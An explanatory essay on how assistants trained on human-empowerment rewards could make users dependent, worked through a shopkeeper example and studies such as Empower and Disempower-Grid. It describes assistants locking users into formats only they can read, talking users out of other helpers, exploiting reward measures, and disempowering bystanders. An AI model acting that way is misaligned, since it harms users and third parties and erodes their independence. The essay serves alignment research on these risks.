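# How AI assistants could make themselves indispensable by displacing other tools, providers and human helpers

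## Empowerment, assistants and dependence on one channel

An AI assistant becomes indispensable to a person when that person could get much less done without it. Such dependence is ordinary, and often a sign that a tool is good. It becomes a problem when the assistant, or the habit of using it, erodes the alternatives, such as competing software, paid professionals, helpful neighbours or the person's own skill. This matters in practice because researchers have started to train assistants on a reward that grows with the user's power to affect the world. The user can exert that power through the assistant itself, so an assistant might in principle score well even as the user loses everything else they relied on. Working out whether this would happen requires some information theory and the economics of customers who cannot easily leave.

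Suppose Ana runs a shop, and on a free afternoon she picks one of eight things to get done. Her assistant can manage any of the eight. Her accountant can file her tax return or settle a query about sales tax, a neighbour who reads Portuguese can tell her what a supplier's letter says, and a spreadsheet can show whether she can afford a second fridge. Together, these three can reach four of the eight outcomes. Only the assistant can deliver the other four, which include a new web page and an appeal against a parking fine.

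A control channel is any route by which Ana brings about an outcome, such as the assistant, the accountant, the neighbour, the spreadsheet or her own labour. An alternative is a control channel that does not run through the assistant. If the accountant does all his work with the same assistant that Ana uses, he is not an alternative, even though he looks like one.

### Power in bits

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a numerical measure of this kind of power, which they called empowerment. They wanted a general-purpose goal for artificial creatures that would cover a chimpanzee's pursuit of rank, a person's pursuit of money and an Othello player's pursuit of positions with many available moves. They thought all three pursuits leave the agent able to do many different things later. Counting the available actions doesn't measure this ability,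 because an agent may have a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same result, which gives it no control over what happens.

Their solution treats the world as a communication line. An action goes in at one end and, some time later, a state of the world comes out at the other (strictly, in the 2005 definition, a reading on the agent's sensors). Mutual information is the amount that the result reveals, on average, about the action that went in. One can also compute it as a difference: the uncertainty about the result before anyone knows the action, less the uncertainty that remains once they do. Mutual information depends on how the agent happens to choose its actions. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest value over all possible ways of choosing, and this maximum is empowerment:

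E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the action or sequence of actions, S the later state, and p(a) the probability with which the agent picks each action.

Suppose Ana picks each of her eight outcomes equally often and the assistant never fails. An onlooker who does not know her choice faces eight equally likely results, which is log2 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty, the equivalent of three yes-or-no questions. Once the onlooker learns what she asked for, no uncertainty remains. The mutual information is 3 bits, and no other pattern of choosing yields more. With only the accountant, the neighbour and the spreadsheet she has four certain outcomes and log2 4 = 2 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of futures she can choose between. Unreliability pulls the figure down, and an assistant that produced one of the eight at random, whatever she asked for, would give her 0 bits. (The arithmetic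 assumes that she picks one outcome at a time, and it leaves out the future in which she does nothing.)

The word "channel" has two meanings in this literature. The channel in "channel capacity" is the whole link between what a person does and what happens afterwards, while a control channel is a single route within that link.

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent that moves one cell per step on an infinite grid. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is about 2.32 bits for one step and 5.93 bits for five. A fixed box blocks some paths and slightly lowers the five-step figure for an agent standing next to it, to 5.86 bits at worst. A box that the agent can push raises the figure to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent then controls the box's position as well as its own. A useful tool similarly gives its user more control, which is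 why a reward for empowerment would favour supplying one.

The definition counts sequences of actions that lead to the same result only once. The companion paper *Empowerment*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. These are the same action to someone who looks only at which page is open, but not to someone who also counts the feeling in each hand. The paper adds that one might still want to tell such actions apart on other grounds, such as cost. On the plain definition, though, a tax return filed by the accountant and one filed by the assistant are one outcome, so Ana has 3 bits with all her channels, the same as with the assistant alone.

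Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the outcomes are useful. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear link to attaining goals, and they replace it with a measure based on the probability that a person would reach each goal in a wide family of possible ones. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how much empowerment and goal attainment can differ, using a constructed world with four goals, seven switches and three time steps. Under one robot policy, the person can flip the switches freely but can't reach any of the goals. Under the other, the switches freeze but the person can reach every goal with certainty. Empowerment is 9 bits under the first policy and about 3.7 bits under the second.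 The two measures also disagree outside contrived cases. Across 50,000 randomly generated states, in which every outcome was a possible goal, the rankings by capacity and by attainment had a mean correlation of only 0.58.

None of this affects Ana's example, since she may want any of the eight outcomes. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty also has log2 k bits on Heitzig and Potham's measure, so the figures of 3 and 2 bits are the same on both measures.

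### What Ana does and what she could do without the assistant

Capacity describes what a person could do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) instead uses effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under the way the person and the assistant actually behave. This is summed over time, with less weight on the distant future. If Ana only ever asks for two of her eight outcomes, equally often, a single choice conveys 1 bit, although her capacity is 3 bits. Myers and colleagues made the change partly because developers can collect samples of what people do, but not of what they would do if they made full use of their options. They also saw it as an advantage that an assistant trained this way supports the things a person tends to pursue and ignores influence that nobody exercises.

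Effective empowerment, however, leaves out unused options. Once Ana stops calling her accountant, he contributes nothing to her effective empowerment, even if he would still answer. He adds nothing to capacity either, since the assistant already covers everything he does. Measuring how Ana would fare without the assistant requires a separate quantity.

Fallback power is what a person could still achieve if the assistant were withdrawn now. Ana's is 2 bits. Indispensability is a person's power with the assistant minus their fallback power, which for Ana is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Fallback power is measured at the moment of withdrawal because alternatives take time to find. Given six months, Ana could find a web designer and learn how parking appeals work, but on the afternoon the assistant goes down she has only her four outcomes.

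A large gap can be harmless. If the assistant learned to do sixteen things instead of eight, its indispensability would rise by one bit and Ana would have lost nothing. If the accountant and the neighbour both moved away, the gap would also widen, but because Ana would now be worse off if she lost the assistant. Telling these cases apart requires tracking the fallback itself.

### Why researchers proposed empowerment as a goal

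The usual approach is for an assistant to infer what a person wants from what they do, and then pursue that. This inference is hard because people act against their own goals, change them, or have not settled on any, and a capable system that pursues a slightly wrong version of someone's wishes can do real damage. An assistant can avoid this inference by aiming for empowerment, which means trying to increase what the person is able to do without predicting what they will choose.

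Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed using empowerment to guide robots that share homes and workplaces with people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot not to harm humans, to obey them and to preserve itself. Salge and Polani argue that a robot cannot understand a word like "harm", whose meaning human lawyers still dispute. A robot could, however, estimate its human partner's empowerment, or how much the partner is able to do, from a short-range forecast of what follows from the partner's actions. Injury lowers a person's empowerment and death reduces it to zero, so a robot that maintains it has a reason to prevent both. The method needs no task description and can be used on robots with quite different bodies. Salge and Polani offered only proof-of-principle scenarios and did not claim a complete account of ethical behaviour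 for robots.

Others turned the proposal into something a machine can learn. *AvE* (Du and colleagues, 2020) used a rough estimate of human empowerment as the objective for an assistant in simple simulated worlds. Myers and colleagues made the estimate practical in larger ones, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to coding assistants built on language models. Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment is a lower bound on the person's average reward. The proof makes the generous assumptions that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over the states of the world and that every state is reachable. Even so, it supports a link between having more influence and being better off that had rested mostly on intuition.

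The argument leaves open where the influence comes from, because neither capacity nor effective empowerment distinguishes power that depends on the assistant from power Ana would keep without it.

### An early warning about agency

A related worry appeared before anyone had trained a language model on empowerment. Much work on AI safety aims to build systems that do what their users intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this is not enough. They say a system can be truthful, avoid coercion and not seek power for itself, and still leave people with fewer options and less capacity to act, because people's interactions with the system partly shape their intentions. Recommendations narrow what someone considers, and the narrower choices feed the next round of recommendations, until few options remain.

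They draw on research into the sense of agency, the feeling that one is the cause of one's actions. That feeling works well enough as a guide in daily life, but people can have it when something else is the cause. Ana will therefore feel in complete control during an afternoon with an assistant that does whatever she asks, regardless of what has happened to the accountant.

The evidence behind the warning is thin. The simulations involve simple learning agents that recommend actions in toy environments. In some of them, the system's influence on a person's values was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences, and the person's goals still shifted drastically. This shows that the effect is possible, but it falls well short of supporting the paper's boldest claim, that systems aligned with intent will converge on reducing human agency by design. The paper is also about superhuman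 systems and sets today's language models aside. A natural objection is that nobody intends to lose their agency, so a system that really followed people's intentions would protect it. The paper's answer is that a system will protect agency reliably only if its designers make that a separate goal with its own penalty. This answer has force even for someone who doubts the rest, because an assistant could meet each of Ana's requests every day for years and still leave her unable to manage on her own.

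### Reliance, lock-in and displacement

Heavy use of an assistant can mean several things, and they call for different degrees of concern.

Ana may give the assistant her sales-tax questions because it answers in seconds and the accountant takes days. He still has her file and would take her back tomorrow. This reliance is useful because it saves her time and leaves her fallback power unchanged.

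Ana might also stay with her old assistant when a new competitor would serve her better, because the old one holds three years of notes on her suppliers, her prices and how she likes her letters written. A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time or stored context by moving to another provider. Lock-in means staying because of that cost, even though another provider is available and would now serve the user better.

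Displacement occurs when an assistant, or people's use of it, reduces the availability or quality of the alternatives themselves. Suppose most shopkeepers on Ana's street move their bookkeeping to assistants, and the accountant closes his practice because he has too few clients. Ana's fallback then shrinks from four outcomes to two. She may not notice for a long time, because she still gets everything she asks for.

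Nobody in that story behaved badly. The shopkeepers chose a service that was better for them, and the accountant closed his practice as a result. Ana could have lost him in other ways. The company that sells the assistant might have made a business decision to drop the export format his software relied on. Or the assistant might have learned in training to keep her books in a form that only it could follow, because doing so went with higher reward. For Ana the result is the same in each case, since she can no longer use the accountant. But a regulator can question a company about its export formats, an engineer can change a reward, and it is not obvious that anyone should do anything about customers who prefer the better product. People who argue about "AI dependence" often conflate these causes, although evidence of one is not evidence of another.

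An assistant that learned to reduce Ana's alternatives is the least familiar of these cases, and it raises two questions. Would a reward for Ana's empowerment encourage an assistant to do this, even though her alternatives are part of what she can do? And if it did, could Ana, the company or an outside auditor distinguish that assistant from a good product that people had come to rely on?

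## When a reward for human empowerment favours removing alternatives

A reward for Ana's empowerment depends on how many outcomes she can choose between, so her assistant gets no extra reward for doing a larger share of her work. A second route to an outcome she can already reach adds nothing to the reward either. The reward therefore gives the assistant no reason to get rid of her accountant or to keep him, so a small pressure from another source can decide whether he stays.

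Five worked examples show where such pressure can come from. Their numbers come from applying the definitions to Ana's shop, not from measurements in any study.

### Five cases in Ana's shop

In case 1, the accountant, the neighbour and the spreadsheet all disappear while the assistant keeps working perfectly. Ana can still bring about all eight outcomes, so her empowerment stays at 3 bits. Her fallback power falls from 2 bits to 0, but the reward doesn't count fallback power.

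There is good reason to count control through a machine as the user's own. *Trust as Extended Control* gives the example of cranes, which let people move loads far beyond their own strength, and treats this as an increase in human empowerment. It would be odd to say that a crane driver has no power over the load. By the same reasoning, though, Ana has full power over her tax return even when only the assistant can file it.

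A designer could get a different answer by describing the outcomes in more detail. If a return filed by the accountant and a return filed by the assistant count as two outcomes, Ana starts with twelve outcomes, or log2 12 ≈ 3.58 bits, and losing her alternatives lowers her empowerment by 0.58 bits. But then adding a second accountant who does exactly what the first does would also raise her empowerment. Someone has to decide which differences matter to Ana, and part of the appeal of empowerment was that nobody had to make such judgements.

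The indifference is exact only for capacity. A program that estimates the score from sampled choices may even give Ana a lower score for having duplicates. Suppose Ana has eight buttons for the assistant and four for alternatives that duplicate some of its outcomes, and she presses all twelve equally often. The four outcomes with two buttons come up twice as often as the others, so the result is a little easier to guess and the mutual information is 2.92 bits. Removing the four duplicate buttons raises it to 3 bits. *AvE* also relies on random actions, but it measures how widely the end states vary, so duplicates could move its estimate in either direction.

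In Case 2, Ana's time and money are limited. To keep her alternatives, she pays the accountant's fee, spends hours updating the spreadsheet and owes the neighbour favours. Suppose she could instead use that time and money for a courier contract and offer same-day delivery. An assistant that cancels the alternatives and signs the contract gives her a ninth outcome, which raises her empowerment from log2 8 = 3 bits to log2 9 ≈ 3.17 bits.

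This can happen without the assistant aiming to be indispensable. It gives up duplicates to get something new, and a human adviser might well suggest the same. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, attribute a related harm to limited space and resources, where an assistant that works for one person can reduce other people's options and treat their loss as part of the environment. The accountant is in the same position as those other people, because the reward counts only Ana's options.

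Human helpers have another disadvantage, which is that they use their own judgement. Say Ana ticks yes or no on a form that asks whether she wants to join a tax scheme, and the accountant submits it. If he always submits what she ticked, she has 1 bit. In case 3 he changes the answer one time in ten, and she cannot predict when. The capacity is then

1 − H(0.1), where H(0.1) = −0.1 log2 0.1 − 0.9 log2 0.9 ≈ 0.47.

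H(0.1) is the uncertainty about the result that remains after seeing Ana's tick. Ana's score is 0.53 bits, and an assistant that took over the form and followed her instructions exactly would nearly double it.

This figure is the same whether the accountant departs from Ana's tick through carelessness or to correct her mistake. Suppose that Ana ticks the wrong box one time in ten and that he catches every slip. She now always gets what she wanted, but the capacity between her tick and the result is still only 0.53 bits, because the formula includes what she ticked and not what she wanted.

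In case 4, a developer tries to be fair by rewarding the assistant only for what it adds, which is Ana's power with the assistant minus her power without it. This difference measures how indispensable the assistant is. If the program recomputes both terms from the current state of the world, the score is 3 − 2 = 1 bit at the start and 3 − 0 = 3 bits once the alternatives are gone. Removing them therefore raises the score by 2 bits, nearly twelve times the gain in case 2, even without a ninth outcome or a meddling helper.

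Fixing the baseline at deployment removes this gain. If "without the assistant" always means the 2 bits that Ana had on the first day, the score stays at 1 bit when her alternatives disappear. But the assistant still loses nothing by removing them, and it can still gain the 0.17 bits from case 2. A frozen baseline also goes out of date when the accountant retires or Ana learns Portuguese. Yang and colleagues measure harm to people around the user by comparing two histories from the same starting point, one with the trained assistant and one with a reference assistant. A similar comparison would help here, since a retirement that would have happened anyway would appear in both histories.

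In case 5, the developer can observe only what Ana does through the assistant, because its logs don't record her calls to the accountant. Suppose she uses the assistant for five outcomes and gets the other three from the accountant and the spreadsheet. Measuring only her control through the assistant gives log2 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Once she gets the other three through the assistant too, the figure rises to 3 bits. Ana had 3 bits of control all along, so the apparent gain of 0.68 bits reflects only a change in how she gets those three outcomes.

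The figure would rise by the same amount whatever had made her move. A developer who trained the assistant on this figure would reinforce whatever the assistant had done beforehand, even if it had talked her out of phoning the accountant.

### What happens when the assistant can fail

So far the assistant has never broken down. Suppose instead that it is unavailable on any given afternoon with probability q, and that Ana knows this before she chooses what to do. If she has kept her alternatives, she has 3 bits on a working afternoon and 2 bits on the others, so her average is 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q. If the assistant has traded them for the ninth outcome, she has 3.17 bits when it works and 0 when it doesn't. The trade raises her average when

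3.17(1 − q) > 3 − q,

which rearranges to 0.17 > 2.17q, or q < 0.078. In case 2, then, displacement pays only when the assistant fails less than about 7.8% of the time.

This is a weak safeguard, since 7.8% is nearly two hours of downtime a day. A shopkeeper would be unlikely to rely on a service that was down that often, so any assistant good enough to tempt Ana away from her accountant probably has less downtime than that, and the safeguard would not apply.

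More generally, suppose displacement gains the person g bits while the assistant works but destroys F bits of fallback power. The reward favours displacement when the failure rate q is below g/(g + F), so the more reliable the assistant is, the smaller the gain needed. If F is 2 bits and the failure rate is 1%, a gain of just over 0.02 bits is enough, which corresponds to 1.4% more outcomes. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 0.14% more outcomes is enough.

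A designer could also protect the fallback directly by adding Ana's fallback power, multiplied by some weight, to the reward. By the same calculation, the weight in case 2 must exceed 0.17/2 ≈ 0.085 to deter displacement. That minimum weight equals the odds of failure, q/(1 − q), at the threshold, so giving fallback power a small weight is equivalent to assuming that failure is slightly more likely.

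In case 1, where no ninth outcome is on offer, any chance of a breakdown breaks the tie and makes removal a loss, although at a failure rate of 1% the loss is only 0.02 bits. The assistant can account for this loss only if it experiences breakdowns in training or has a model that predicts them. If it trains only in simulations where it always works, it will learn the answer for q = 0, however often the real service goes down.

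### Heitzig and Potham's measure of power

Heitzig and Potham (2025) developed a more elaborate objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and revised it in the 2026 paper. This objective is a useful test because they designed it to prevent people from losing power and built in a preference for reliability.

The calculation starts with a single goal, defined as any set of states of the world that a person might want. The goal-attainment capability, C, is roughly the probability that the person reaches that goal, discounted for each step of delay. It is 1 if the world is already in such a state and 0 if the person can never reach one. The robot calculates C from its own planned behaviour and a model of how the person behaves when pursuing the goal, including their mistakes.

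Individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

I = log2 of the sum of C^ζ over all goals.

When success is certain, every term is 1 and the sum just counts goals, so Ana still has 3 bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) matters when success is uncertain. Suppose one person can choose between two certain results, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two further results. The first person has two goals at C = 1, and the second has four at C = 0.5. With ζ = 1, both sums are 2, so both people have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the second sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the person with the coin tosses has 0 bits. Any ζ above 1 ranks the certain results higher because it leaves 1 unchanged but shrinks fractions, with smaller fractions shrinking proportionally more.

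Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements. One is that power should rise when some capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Together with a requirement about delays, this means ζ must be greater than 1. They prefer ζ = 2 because it makes the measure symmetric around zero. Someone with full control over which of k results occurs then has log2 k bits of power, and someone who gets one of the k at random, whatever they do, has minus log2 k bits.

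This measure corrects the mistake in case 3. When Ana ticks the wrong box one time in ten and nobody checks, she reaches each of her two goals with C = 0.9, which gives log2(2 × 0.81) ≈ 0.70 bits. The accountant who catches every slip raises her power to 1 bit. If Ana never slips and he changes one answer in ten, he lowers her power from 1 bit to 0.70. These figures ignore the discount for delay. For the same reason, Heitzig and Potham find that their robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before it obeys, whereas a robot that maximises channel capacity would have no reason to ask.

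But it does not remove the indifference in case 1, because they also require C to depend only on the probabilities of the possible courses of events. If two arrangements give Ana the same chances of reaching the same goals, they score the same, whoever does the work. An example in the 2025 paper shows how far control can shift under such a rule. A robot opens a series of boxes full of switches that each control some part of the world. In every box, fewer than half the switches have labels that a human can read. The robot hands those over at once and keeps the rest, because passing on switches that the person can't use would delay the next box. The person's power grows with every box, but more slowly than the robot's.

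Allowing for human error can even favour removing alternatives. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would limit the number of options it offers, because people choose less accurately from long menus. Their model of human error also gives a reason to remove the duplicates from Ana's twelve buttons. Suppose that with eight buttons she presses the right one about 91% of the time. Adding the four duplicates makes it easier to hit the outcomes that now have two buttons and harder to hit the rest. With ζ = 2, her measured power falls by about 0.03 bits overall. If the assistant never fails, it can therefore raise her measured power by removing her accountant. This effect depends on treating him as one more button among twelve. Most people don't think of their accountant that way, but a program needs some representation of him and might use this one.

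The later steps of the calculation protect people better. When the objective combines the power of several people, it gives extra weight to those who have little. At a moderate setting (ξ = 1 in the paper's notation), someone with k certain outcomes adds a penalty of 1/k to a total that the robot tries to keep low. Suppose that Ana and her accountant each have eight outcomes in their own lives, and that displacing him raises hers to nine and cuts his to four. The total penalty rises from 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25 to 1/9 + 1/4 ≈ 0.36, so the robot should leave him in business. It does so only because he would lose outcomes, so if his own assistant restored those four, the robot would no longer have a reason to avoid displacing him, even though Ana would still have no accountant. The spreadsheet and a competing assistant get no such protection, because they are not people.

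### What a backup adds to a reliable assistant

The preference for reliability should favour backups, because a second route to a goal makes success more likely. How much it favours them depends on how reliable the assistant already is.

Suppose the assistant carries out each of Ana's eight requests with probability 0.99. With ζ = 2, the sum is 8 × 0.99² ≈ 7.841, so her power is 2.971 bits. Suppose she then gets back the accountant, the neighbour and the spreadsheet, and they make up for nine out of ten of the assistant's failures in the four tasks they can do. C rises to 0.999 for those tasks, and the sum becomes 4 × 0.99² + 4 × 0.999² ≈ 7.912. Getting all her alternatives back therefore raises her power by 0.013 bits, to 2.984 bits.

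A ninth outcome at the same reliability would add 0.17 bits, about thirteen times as much. The trade in case 2 therefore still increases individual power on Heitzig and Potham's measure. With these backups, it does so as long as fewer than 11.6% of requests fail. With ζ = 1 the limit would be 21.7%, so the preference for reliability makes displacement harder to justify, but it makes little difference to an assistant that fails once in a hundred requests. These limits differ from the earlier 7.8% because they assume that individual requests fail, not that the assistant is down for the whole afternoon. A much larger exponent would protect backups better, with the limit falling to about 2.4% at ζ = 10, but a goal that Ana has an even chance of reaching would then count for less than a thousandth as much as a certain one.

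A difference of 0.013 bits may also be too small to guide behaviour. Heitzig and Potham don't have the robot always take the highest-scoring action, because the scores might be wrong. Instead, it picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's score in bits and β sets how strongly it favours high scores. With β = 5, the value they used in their 2025 gridworld run, a robot choosing between keeping and discarding Ana's backups, with nothing else at stake, would keep them about 51% of the time.

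That would matter a great deal if the assistant faced the choice repeatedly and could not reverse it. After ten such choices, the backups would have about one chance in a thousand of surviving. A real assistant would not drift towards removing alternatives this quickly, because it has thousands of possible actions and hardly any of them would close an accountant's practice. Still, a preference this weak would do little to stop the assistant if some other pressure pushed it towards removing them.

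### Making the assistant expect its own failure

Heitzig and Potham recognise that their objective does not by itself discourage dependence. Both papers list discouraging dependence among the behaviours that need an extra adjustment, and both suggest making the system assume a small probability that it will start to act at random or even to minimise human power. Because the assistant then assumes it might become useless or hostile, it has a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

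An appendix to the 2026 paper gives two versions. In one, the designer adds to the robot's model of the world a chance δ, at every step, that the robot becomes defunct and does nothing, either temporarily or permanently. The appendix sets δ above 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which the robot discounts each future step. In the other version, the robot may become permanently corrupted, and the calculation reverses the sign of human power from that point. The appendix contains no worked example, but the paper's formula for long-term power is simple enough to try on case 2.

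For one person, with the remaining settings at 1, a moment in which she has k certain outcomes costs 1/k, and the robot tries to minimise the discounted total of these costs. If Ana keeps her alternatives, each step costs 1/8 while the assistant works and 1/4 after it has failed for good. If it has swapped them for a ninth outcome, each step costs 1/9 at first and 1 after the failure. Let x = γδ/(1 − γ), which is the weight of the time after the failure relative to the time before it. Displacement pays when

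1/9 + x < 1/8 + x/4,

which gives x < 1/54. With γ = 0.99, the value in most of Heitzig and Potham's own examples, that means δ < 0.019% per step.

So a small probability can be enough. The recommended minimum, 1% per step when γ is 0.99, is more than fifty times the probability required in this example. At that rate, even a trade that gave Ana unlimited new outcomes would not make up for losing her fallback, because a moment with no choice at all counts so heavily in the total.

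But an assumed 1% chance of breaking down at each step compounds to 63% over a hundred steps, which is roughly the robot's planning horizon with a discount factor of 0.99. If a designer took "small probability" to mean a 1% chance of failure over the whole hundred steps, δ would be about 0.01%, and the assistant would still displace Ana's alternatives.

The result also depends on what kind of failure the assistant expects. The table gives the failure rate that the assistant must assume before the reward stops favouring displacement in case 2, with γ = 0.99.

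| Failure the assistant expects | Minimum assumed rate per step |
|---|---|
| It stops for good, and Ana never finds replacements | 0.019% |
| It stops for good, and Ana regains her old fallback after ten steps | 0.20% |
| It stops for one step at a time | 1.8% |
| It acts at random for good, whether or not she asks it to | 0.0016% |
| It refuses every request for good, scored with the reversed sign | No rate is high enough |

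Short outages are the weak point. When each failure lasts only one step, looking further ahead does not add to its weight, and the assistant has to assume that it is down 1.8% of the time. A rate just above the recommended 1% would not be enough. Yet short outages are what users of an online service mostly encounter. (The difference between temporary and permanent loss also explains why Heitzig and Potham's robot usually leaves its pause button enabled but disables a button that would destroy it.)

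The second row shows how much the result depends on the assistant's own forecasts. If the assistant believes that Ana would soon find another accountant, the rate it must assume rises about tenfold. That belief would support a plan to stop paying her current accountant and spend his fee on something else. Heitzig and Potham warn in general terms that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world, and an overly optimistic estimate of how quickly people recover would be an example.

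Random behaviour is a much stronger deterrent than silence. An assistant that produced one of nine results at random every afternoon would leave Ana, with no alternatives, at minus 3.17 bits, below the 0 bits that corresponds to having no choice. The figure in the table assumes the assistant acts without waiting for a request, and her alternatives would override it if she still had them. If she could ignore it, the case would be the same as the first row.

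The last row points to a problem in the formula itself. Reversing the sign is meant to make the corrupted robot pursue the opposite of human power, and then let the sound robot count the damage correctly, but it also reverses how the length of the future affects the long-term score. Penalties add up over time, so a longer future normally lowers the score. After the reversal, a longer future raises it. With γ = 0.99, a permanent future in which Ana has no choices should carry a penalty of 100, and one in which she keeps her four alternatives should carry a penalty of 25. The reversal changes these penalties to 0.01 and 0.0025. The difference between them is too small to outweigh even the modest benefit of a ninth outcome, however likely the assistant thinks corruption is.

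The designer could repair this by letting the corrupted robot choose its actions by the reversed score, but evaluating what happens to Ana with the ordinary one. The threshold for an assistant that refuses every request would then be 0.019%, as in the first row. However, the program would have to keep two sets of values for every corrupted state, which the change of sign was presumably meant to avoid.

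Even in a version that works, an assistant that assumes a 1% chance of permanent failure at every step will put a good deal of effort into a future that may never arrive. Under the same formula, it would choose to leave Ana with six outcomes while it works and five after it fails, rather than eight and four. She would lose two things she could have done today and gain one she could do without the assistant. Some people would accept that trade-off and others would not, but the designer decides for all of them by choosing the failure rate. The rate can't simply be learned from the assistant's record, because it would fall towards zero as the service became more reliable, and the protection would disappear with it.

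## What experiments show about assistants' behaviour

The sums for Ana's shop show what a reward would favour, but a trained assistant might never discover the behaviour that scores best, or might do something similar for reasons unrelated to its reward. Researchers have trained a few assistants on human empowerment, mostly in small simulated worlds. Others have tested chatbots people already use, which companies train on other signals, such as human ratings.

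### Assistants trained on empowerment

In 2024 Myers and colleagues replaced the random trials that Du and colleagues had used in *AvE* with contrastive learning, in which a neural network learns to distinguish states that followed an action from states drawn from elsewhere. The better the network can do this, the more the action must have influenced what came later. Both groups worked in worlds that resembled grids or video games. As Yang and colleagues point out, this line of research either paired one assistant with one simulated user or treated other people as adversaries, so the user had no helper like Ana's accountant for the assistant to displace.

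Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to complete code as a programmer types. They reason that much of this code is boilerplate, the routine text that any such program needs. Because boilerplate is easy to predict, writing it gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. An assistant can write the boilerplate and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

Their method, Empower, starts from finished programs. It cuts each program at a random point and uses a language model to calculate how probable the following text is, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then keeps the longest stretch of i tokens that satisfies

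−log2 p(next i tokens | text so far) < η,

which means that their combined probability stays above 2^−η. The assistant trains on that stretch. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and the next four tokens have probabilities of 98%, 95%, 90% and 60%. The first three have a combined probability of 84%, and the fourth would bring it down to 50%, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and stop.

This rule is related to effective empowerment because the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. A predictable token can therefore have only a small influence on the later text. An unpredictable token may also have little influence. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. The rule is therefore better at finding steps that matter little than steps that matter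 a lot.

Ellis and colleagues trained a programming assistant with Empower, a method that uses a probability rule to choose the completions the assistant learns from. The training data were a language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 programming-contest questions. In simulations where a language model played the programmer, the success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with an assistant trained on completions chosen without the rule.

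They then recruited 18 people. Each spent 25 minutes on a problem alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was the Empower assistant, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use Empower. It made 38% fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and participants accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant. They also deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower. Eleven of the 18 found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance.

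On these figures, each person accepted on average about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, so it probably contributed much less of the final text. People in this study therefore preferred the assistant that did less for them.

That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about displacement because the assistant was trained only to imitate selected text. It never tried an action, observed the effect on someone's options and adjusted, so it could not learn that removing an alternative might go unpenalised. The study also didn't measure what participants could do alone afterwards. A second unassisted session would have measured this, although half an hour of help is unlikely to change anyone's abilities much.

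Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to assistants that act on a person's behalf, which would automatically take the actions that the person would predictably have taken. One of Ana's most predictable actions is sending her quarterly figures to her accountant. An assistant that copied this action would send the figures, and the accountant would keep the work. But if its developers described the action as "getting the tax return filed", the assistant might do the return itself.

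Heitzig and Potham used trial-and-error learning, which gives a robot more room to find its own solutions. They placed a robot and a person in a small grid, with a locked door between the person and the cell they wanted to reach. The robot had no information about which cell that was and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the person's way, without being rewarded separately for any of these steps.

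The door stays open once the robot has unlocked it, so the most empowering action also leaves the person able to manage without the robot. If the door swung shut by itself, the robot could either wedge it open and leave, or stay and hold it. The person could walk through either way, but holding the door would leave them dependent on the robot, while the wedge would still work if the robot broke down.

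### What happens to a bystander

Yang and colleagues added a bystander to the user and the assistant. Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, places all three in a grid with walls and movable boxes. The grid was five cells by five in their main experiments. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal cell, and whoever reaches their goal gets a new one elsewhere. Boxes block both of them.

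Yang and colleagues train the assistant on one of two rewards, neither of which includes the bystander. One is the user's effective empowerment. The other, goal inference, rewards the assistant for working out where the user is heading and helping them get there. They count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander has any less empowerment than with an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, out of 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability.

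| What the assistant can do | Trained on empowerment | Trained on goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Most of these figures have a standard error of four or five percentage points. The results under the two rewards differ by a statistically significant amount only for the assistants that can move any box, with or without freezing.

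The percentages measure how often the bystander lost power, not how much. If even the smallest loss counts, an assistant that helped the bystander as often as it harmed them would score about 50%. Most of the table is therefore weaker evidence of harm than it looks, and the 96% is the clear exception. The layouts also aren't typical of shared spaces, because the program that generates them puts boxes right beside the user, who needs help from the start.

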